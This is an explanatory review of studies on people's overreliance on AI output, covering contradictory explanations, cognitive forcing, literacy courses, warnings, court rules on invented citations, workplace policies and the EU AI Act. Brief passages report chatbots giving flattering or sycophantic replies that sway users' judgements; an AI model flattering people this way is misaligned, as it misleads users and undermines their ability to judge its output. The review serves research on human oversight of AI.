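A contradiction in an explanation can alert people to a wrong answer even when they know nothing about the subject. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted the wrong answers with contradictory explanations 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for those with consistent explanations.

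Three questions are a small sample, and their answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this uncertainty by using both consistent and contradictory replies to the same questions. Its 604 participants accepted 85 per cent of the consistent answers and 62 per cent of the contradictory ones.

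This doesn't mean they made better decisions, because half of the contradictory answers were right. Contradictions are a useful cue only if they are more common in wrong answers than in right ones. That was true in the earlier experiment, where none of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself. It may not be true of long reports, where a model can reach a sound conclusion and still give two different figures for the same quantity.

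Software could look for contradictions and mark them so that people don't have to find them on their own. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* cites an experiment in which highlighting inconsistencies in explanations reduced overreliance.

People also notice when separate answers disagree. Before the main experiment with Theta, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and one said they trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently. An interface could show such disagreements by generating several answers and comparing them, but it would miss any mistake the model makes every time.

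### Arguments for and against

Showing people arguments for and against an answer gives them a reason to doubt it without telling them to reject it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, people who saw both sides accepted right answers somewhat more often and wrong ones somewhat less often than people who saw only the answer, though either difference could be due to chance.

Opposing arguments seemed to help people with some knowledge of the problem most, since a reader has to be able to tell which argument is better. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem given more time, 64.0 per cent of judgements were correct with both sides and 47.4 per cent with only the answer. Among those who could not solve it at all, the figure was 56.7 per cent with both sides, slightly below the 58.9 per cent for people who saw the model's reasoning trace. The results for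 this second group don't support the paper's conclusion that showing both sides helps most when people lack confidence in their own ability.

Much office work has no single right answer to accept or reject. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers know how to reduce factual errors, and that the more lasting danger is people accepting adequate work without thinking about it. Their prototype helps people shortlist rows in a spreadsheet. The AI suggests criteria, sorts the rows, and writes "provocations", short notes on the criteria's risks, weaknesses and possible alternatives. For example, someone shortlisting suppliers by price might see a note that the cheapest could be the slowest to deliver.

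The paper describes a design and a research agenda rather than a trial, so it provides no evidence that provocations improve decisions. Provocations could also become tiresome. An AI that can always find something to criticise will criticise good criteria too, which would make provocations another kind of general warning.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they accept advice. AI researchers usually trace the idea to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which found that such steps can reduce overreliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the example of asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Other designs delay the advice or leave out its conclusion.

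The implied answers that Bo and colleagues tested are a form of cognitive forcing. On the logic questions, they reduced people's use of wrong advice by 19 percentage points and of right advice by 8, though the second figure could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, implied answers would do more harm than good when less than about 30 per cent of the advice is wrong. This calculation treats avoiding a piece of wrong advice as worth as much as using a piece of right advice, which probably overstates the benefit, because many people who rejected wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own.

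With the jars, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves to learn the number the AI recommended. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent when the advice was helpful, and from 85 to 57 per cent when it was unhelpful. People mostly just used the advice less. They also spent almost twice as long on it, relative to the time they had taken on their first estimate.

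Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants thought the advice wasn't worth the effort of getting to it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that supports this reasoning, finding that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If so, a step that opens the relevant page at the relevant paragraph should help more than one that only slows people down.

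The experiment may underestimate cognitive forcing, because everyone in it, including the group with plain advice, had to answer before seeing the advice. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about people who go straight to the AI, as many workers do. With a report that has five references, the worker has no first answer to give, so the step would have to take a different form. For example, the software could require the worker to open the two most important sources before exporting the report.

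People tend not to like these steps even when they work. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites studies in which prompting people to deliberate reduced their overreliance but led them to give lower ratings. In the comparison by Bo and colleagues, participants found the advice less helpful with any of the three changes, including the brief disclaimer. *Is That Clear?* also cites a more promising approach, in which questions designed to make people reason about an answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

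### When the change is in what people believe

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides attempts to reduce overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. The trials of disclaimers, links and implied answers measured which answers people accepted, but not whether their beliefs about how a model works changed. A participant could reject more answers after reading a disclaimer and still believe that the model looks everything up in a database.

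Degachi and colleagues studied users' beliefs by adding features to a search chatbot one at a time. Their 16 participants first used a version that showed only the answer. The next version listed its sources, and the one after that also showed the search query the software had written from the user's question. The last version added a yes-or-no label indicating whether the response was in the source documents.

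The researchers hoped people would learn from the sources that the system searched the web, and from the query how it used the earlier conversation. Neither feature worked well for this purpose. People liked the query, but mainly because they could paste it into a search engine and continue there. Two participants worked out from the query and the links together that the system had searched online. The participants who understood the new features best already knew that some chatbots can search.

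The features still helped with checking. One participant opened a link during a task about identifying mushrooms, found that the page did not mention mushrooms, and decided to look at all the other sources. Another became less careful towards the end. Average satisfaction fell from 5.0 out of 7 with the plain version to 4.3 with the version with the most features, although everyone used the versions in the same order and may have been getting tired. The study did not measure how many wrong answers people accepted.

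Chen and colleagues measured both beliefs and reliance in American adults with no special knowledge of AI or computer science. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, and showed each to a different group. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. A fourth group saw no video.

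In the first study, 470 people then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings of both thinking and feeling, but not of bodily states. The machine and tool videos did not detectably change these ratings. However, the machine video made people feel more positive about language models than those who saw no video, so explaining how the technology works evidently doesn't always make people warier of it.

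The second study, nine months later, replicated the effect of the companion video and added eight questions with answers from Theta. The beliefs had almost no effect on reliance. People who saw no video accepted 75.8 per cent of Theta's answers, compared with 75.1 per cent after the machine video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video and 76.6 per cent after the companion video.

The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video accepted only 57 per cent of the contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62 per cent across all groups. The questions were too obscure for most people to know the answers and Theta gave no sources, so contradictions were almost the only thing a careful reader could catch. If a belief made people read more carefully, the effect would appear only in these answers. But half of the contradictory answers were right, so rejecting more of them was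 not necessarily an improvement.

The study doesn't settle whether correcting a folk theory improves oversight. Believing that a model has intentions is different from believing that it looks up its references, and nobody tested the second belief. Unlike office workers, participants also couldn't look anything up. A fair test would correct the belief that the model looks up its references and then count how many people open the sources.

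### Beyond a single session

Nearly all of these trials lasted less than an hour, and beliefs can shift within that time. Chen and colleagues had some participants rate the mental capacities of language models right after the video and others after using Theta, a not very reliable model, for eight questions. Among those who had seen the companion video, the average rating for thinking was 5.83 in the first group and 5.41 in the second, so using Theta had already undone part of the video's effect.

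Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, ran a longer trial in which 45 frequent chatbot users used chatbots as usual for two weeks with a browser extension installed. After each reply, the extension sent the exchange to another model, by default one from a different company, to check for 14 kinds of problem, including unjustified confidence, possible hallucinations and flattery. A small notice under the reply then showed whether the second model had found any. Users could ignore the notice or click on it to see the reason and the passages concerned.

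This cue is meant to be targeted, and people found it useful and not very disruptive. Nearly all reported becoming more aware of possible harms, and one realised that chatbots may be wrong more often than expected. But Elangovan and colleagues found that greater awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour. In the experiment with the videos, too, people's beliefs were easier to change than their behaviour. The notice also depends on the second model's accuracy. If it flags too many sound replies, people will learn to ignore it, and if it misses an invented reference, they may assume the reply has been checked.

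Time pressure is likely to weaken changes that rely on people's effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they have a lot on their minds. Participants on a fixed fee have some reason to hurry, but nobody is waiting for their answer in a meeting, and Degachi and colleagues set no time limit. A notice that takes a second to read may keep more of its effect under a deadline than an implied answer that doubles the time spent on the advice.

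Being watched also affects how often people open sources. The 16 people who used ChatGPT in front of a researcher opened them at a rate of 63.8 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the 308 who took part online. The tasks and products also differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap, but a worker alone at a desk is probably more like the online participants.

The tasks are the biggest obstacle to applying these results to workers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most ways of reducing overreliance target decisions between right and wrong options, and fewer target writing, where people use AI to be productive and don't want interruptions. The answers in these trials also came from models that are now old. If newer models make fewer mistakes, any change that causes people to reject right answers will lead them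 to reject more right answers for each error it catches.

Getting people to check more is useful only if it leads to better answers. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) studied 22 people who each did four search tasks with a chatbot and a web search engine side by side. They checked almost nothing when they used only the chatbot, and checked more when they used both. But across the 88 sessions, the correlation between doing any checking and ending with the right answer was only 0.03.

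## Trials of training, warnings and workplace rules

An employer who can't redesign an assistant can still train the people who use it, warn them about its errors, or set rules about what they must check. Few controlled trials have tested these steps on employees. The main recent trial with office workers measured the quality of their documents rather than how the workers checked them, and most other trials recruited students or members of the public.

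### From a four-minute text to a twenty-hour course

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Both introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one, which took 4.3 minutes to read on average, also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed screenshots of hallucinations and gave tips for using it well. Immediately afterwards, the students worked on eight maths puzzles with answers from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong.

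Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 per cent of the right answers, compared with 19.1 per cent, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). If both differences are real and both kinds of error matter equally, the longer text would do more harm than good unless the AI was wrong more than about 71 per cent of the time.

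The longer text made students feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. It did not make them spend longer on their decisions. Across the two groups, students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so they seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sample was very small, and the researchers excluded five students for skimming the longer text, a rule that affected only one group. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier trial in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error, but they note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from language models.

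A short lesson can have a more selective effect. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues studied 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both lessons made people less willing to ask it risky questions but did not change their willingness to ask safer ones. However, the trial measured what people intended to ask, which is different from whether they would check the answers.

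The best results for behaviour come from a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not, all aged about 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. The pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

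Two days later, everyone solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other pupils. The groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates. When workshop pupils did use an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores.

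The school's timetable, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. The other pupils had no lesson, so the trial can't show whether the explanation, the practice or just two hours of attention made the difference. Asking the chatbot a follow-up question also doesn't verify its answer, and Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking against outside sources from both the workshop and the test.

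A much longer course did not protect doctors from errors in AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025 they diagnosed six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, they lowered scores on the cases with faulty recommendations by about 28 points.

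Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 per cent of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial doesn't show that the course was useless, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tried to change a folk theory directly in their trial with office workers, reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*. They studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap during a training day, all of whom had access to Microsoft's Copilot. The morning group learned about Copilot's features and basic prompts. The afternoon group's training challenged the picture of AI as a search engine and presented it instead as a "thought partner" or "smart intern". Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about the company's use of AI.

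The second kind of training was associated with higher quality only among the best documents. Beliefs about AI also shifted more in the afternoon group, but the researchers think these employees were probably recovering from an earlier task that day. Time of day may explain some of the results, and the main analysis included only 210 documents. More importantly for oversight, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored the documents for understanding, strategy and completeness, so an employee could have included a false statement without losing a mark.

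### Teaching a mechanism or a procedure

Most of these courses aim to teach people both how a model works, for example that it predicts text, and what to do, such as opening every cited source and finding the passage that supports the claim.

An office worker who has learned only the mechanism must still take four steps before checking the references in the report on staff turnover. The worker must realise that prediction can produce a false reference, suspect that it has done so here, remember this while finishing the report, and decide that the check is worth ten minutes. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones had, the worker would check only 41 per cent of the time. Correcting all six of Lin's misconceptions would help more with the first two steps than with the last two. A general theory also does not show which answers are wrong, which may be why the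 Estonian students rejected so many right ones.

A procedure can work even if the worker's theory is wrong. Someone who believes the assistant found its references in a catalogue will still discover an invented article by trying to open it. The calculator users Norman observed were similarly safe because they cleared every machine, whether or not it needed clearing. A procedure can also specify when to check, such as before sending a report, so the worker doesn't have to think of it at the right moment.

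But people can follow a procedure badly. A worker told to "verify the sources" may ask a second chatbot, or open five pages without reading them. Some understanding of how language models work helps, because it explains why a model's reassurance doesn't count as a check. It also helps when the procedure doesn't cover a new kind of error.

Studies of careful users suggest other habits worth teaching. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on it less tended to make sure they understood the task first and to go through the material in detail, while those who relied on it more heavily often skipped this step and pasted in whole paragraphs. This doesn't prove that the habits prevented errors, since people who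 knew more or cared more may have been the ones who worked that way.

No published trial seems to have compared the two aims directly. A good trial would randomly assign employees to learn the mechanism, the procedure, both or neither. A month later, they would review a report with one invented reference and one real reference that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The report should also include sound references, to show whether employees reject those too.

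### Warnings

Warnings are very short and usually don't explain how a model works or give a detailed procedure to follow. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that could each fit two diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time when they also saw a prominent warning and 15.3 per cent when they didn't.

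The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The students also rarely followed the advice, so a warning could hardly reduce their reliance on it. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

Other warnings have changed people's opinions of AI without clearly improving their decisions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, but did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Confidence rose among people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge, but not among those who scored poorly, who lost more trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw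 a flattering chatbot, but did not change its influence on how right they thought they had been in a personal conflict or on whether they intended to make amends.

### Literacy, overconfidence and looking for faults

People who know more about AI sometimes overestimate their own performance more. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which ChatGPT users of all skill levels overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), participants who reported higher AI literacy performed better at judging AI-generated videos but also overestimated themselves more.

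Knowledge can help workers spot errors and also make them check less, if it raises their confidence faster than their accuracy. Suppose a course raises the share of errors a worker spots from 60 to 70 per cent, while the worker's own estimate of that share rises from 65 to 85 per cent. The worker now catches more errors, but is also more likely to skip a second check that would catch the rest.

These correlations don't show that teaching causes overconfidence. People who rate their AI literacy highly may rate themselves highly on everything, including the task in the experiment. When Puppart and Aru assigned the teaching at random, students who read the longer text were no more confident in their answers than the others.

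The same problem makes questionnaires a poor way to evaluate a course. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults played the part of a language model going through training and afterwards reported higher AI literacy than a comparison group (55.2 against 51.4 points). The Estonian students also reported learning more, but made no better use of ChatGPT's answers. In the French school, pupils' reports about their use of AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict their behaviour or performance.

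In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) took a more active approach by asking 254 people in the United States to look for a chatbot's faults themselves. They recorded 551 conversations. Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they considered the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems.

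According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a session of trick questions as a personal audit that the chatbot had passed. Finding no faults is some evidence of reliability, but how much depends on how likely the questions were to expose them. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a chatbot has a particular bias. If the user's questions had a 20 per cent chance of exposing that bias, a clean session should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent. It should fall to 9 per cent if an expert asked questions with a 90 per cent chance of exposing the bias and still found nothing. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that lay users had sensible concerns but lacked good ways of testing them.

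Poor searching doesn't explain why trust also rose among people who did find faults. The researchers suggest that participants judged the chatbot largely by how well it performed and how useful it was. Some of the increase may have come simply from using a helpful chatbot for a while. Participants in training therefore need to see the faults they missed, which a trainer can arrange by using answers with known errors and going through the errors at the end.

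### Court rules and penalties

Lawyers were responsible for the accuracy of their filings long before language models existed, but some courts have now added specific rules. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court began in May 2026 to require that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can follow this rule without any theory of how ChatGPT works. The rule clearly covers invented cases, but a lawyer might satisfy its wording without reading a real case to see whether it supports the argument. A law librarian points out in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* that the older duty still requires that reading.

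Penalties have also grown. The lawyers in the Mata case and their firm paid $5,000 in 2023, while a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs in March 2026. A larger penalty makes an undetected error more expensive, but it doesn't change how likely a lawyer thinks an error is. A lawyer who believes that a model can't invent a case will expect to lose nothing, however large the penalty. Publicity about a penalty may correct that belief, but only if the lawyer sees that their own tool can make the same error.

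The number of reported cases rose while the penalties did, but this doesn't prove that penalties fail, because more lawyers were also using AI. A fair test of Florida's rule would check random samples of filings from before and after the change, in Florida and in similar states without such a rule:

effect of the rule = change in the false-citation rate in Florida − change in the other states

Counting court decisions would be less reliable, because a new rule may also make judges look harder for false citations. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the rule changes what lawyers do.

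Some courts require lawyers to disclose AI use so that others know which filings to double-check. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told NPR that these labels will soon become useless because nearly all legal software will include AI. If every filing carries the label, readers can't use it to identify the risky ones.

### Employers' policies

The Gap trial suggests that a workplace rule can make work worse, although it did not test a rule about verification. Pairs of employees in the afternoon group had to meet on a video call, discuss a plan aloud and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Pairs in the morning group could work however they liked. The afternoon pairs produced far fewer documents, and the quality was lower.

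Only 37 of the 165 employees the researchers classified in that group followed the procedure as intended. Another 77 could not meet, and 51 met but did not use Copilot together. An employer who assumed that everyone who received the policy had adopted it would have been wrong about more than three-quarters of them. A rule to open every source could fail in the same way if workers lacked access to the journals or time to read them.

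Review and disclosure policies have not had even this kind of test. A second reader can catch an invented reference, but in the Mata case LoDuca read the brief only for flow and grammar before signing it. Disclosure would tell the reader what to look for, but some of the workers Xia and colleagues interviewed feared that coworkers would think less of them, which is a reason not to disclose.

MIT (2026) proposes that employers make workers accountable for AI-assisted work and sometimes insert errors to test them. The proposal has no trial results, but planting errors would give employers a known number of mistakes to check against, which ordinary work lacks. If a worker caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate would be 60 per cent. If the same worker also found six real errors, the work probably contained about ten, of which four were missed. This estimate assumes that planted and real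 errors are equally easy to find. The employer would also have to remove every planted error before passing the work on.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and two of its provisions concern the people who use AI. Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to companies that provide AI systems or use them at work. Article 14 covers human oversight and applies only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and affected both articles.

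Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It originally required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, companies have instead had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not "guarantee any specific level" of it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, since the original version already required only best efforts.

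The European Commission wanted to replace the duty with a task for itself and national governments, but the duty stayed because the European Parliament insisted on it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The reasons given in the regulation concern the burden on companies, especially small ones, rather than whether the first version had changed how staff check AI output. A company could probably count a short text like the Estonian one towards its duty, even though that text did not make students better at using ChatGPT's answers.

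Article 14 is closer to what this literature means by oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The 2026 regulation did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the requirement where other EU law gives equal or better protection.

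Article 14 therefore can't explain what workers do today. Even once it applies, it will not normally cover an assistant that helps write a report on staff turnover, though it could cover software that ranks employees for promotion. The trial with physicians also gives some reason to doubt that awareness will be enough, because planted errors lowered their scores even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output critically.

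### Lessons that go out of date

Training that starts from examples of errors depends on the product continuing to make them. A lesson can remain true of some products while misleading people about the one they use:

| Lesson | Where it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "It invents references" | An assistant without web search | With search, the worker confirms that the source exists and never checks whether it supports the claim |
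| "It knows nothing recent" | An assistant without web search | With search, the worker rejects correct current information |
| "It is bad at arithmetic" | An older model without a calculator | The worker repeats a correct division and misses that it used the wrong headcount |
| "It only writes text" | A chatbot that can't use tools | With an agent, the worker waits for a draft to check after the emails have gone out |

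The first row already matters in legal work. A lawyer trained only on the Mata case might look up every case name and still miss a misstatement of what a real case decided.

Old lessons can also make people refuse useful help. Ryser and colleagues found that two participants used language models less after encountering hallucinations. That may have been sensible for the products they used at the time, but the downside of such caution grows as models improve. If the text that Puppart and Aru tested had the same effect on answers that were right 90 per cent of the time, people would reject about 16 more right answers in every hundred, while the number of wrong answers they accepted would fall by less than one.

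Trials go out of date too. The French pupils mostly used GPT-4o mini, an old model by the time their results appeared. One way round this is to plant errors, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did in a later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Researchers can then test whether people catch mistakes even when the model itself makes few, but the planted mistakes may be unlike those of a current model.

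Employers can keep training useful for longer by naming the product and date in each lesson and replacing old examples with recent errors from their own work. They can also teach workers to find out whether the assistant searched the web for a particular answer, since this determines which check to make first. Comparing a claim with the relevant passage in its source will probably stay useful after a product changes, because it exposes unsupported claims whether the model invented the reference or misread a real page.
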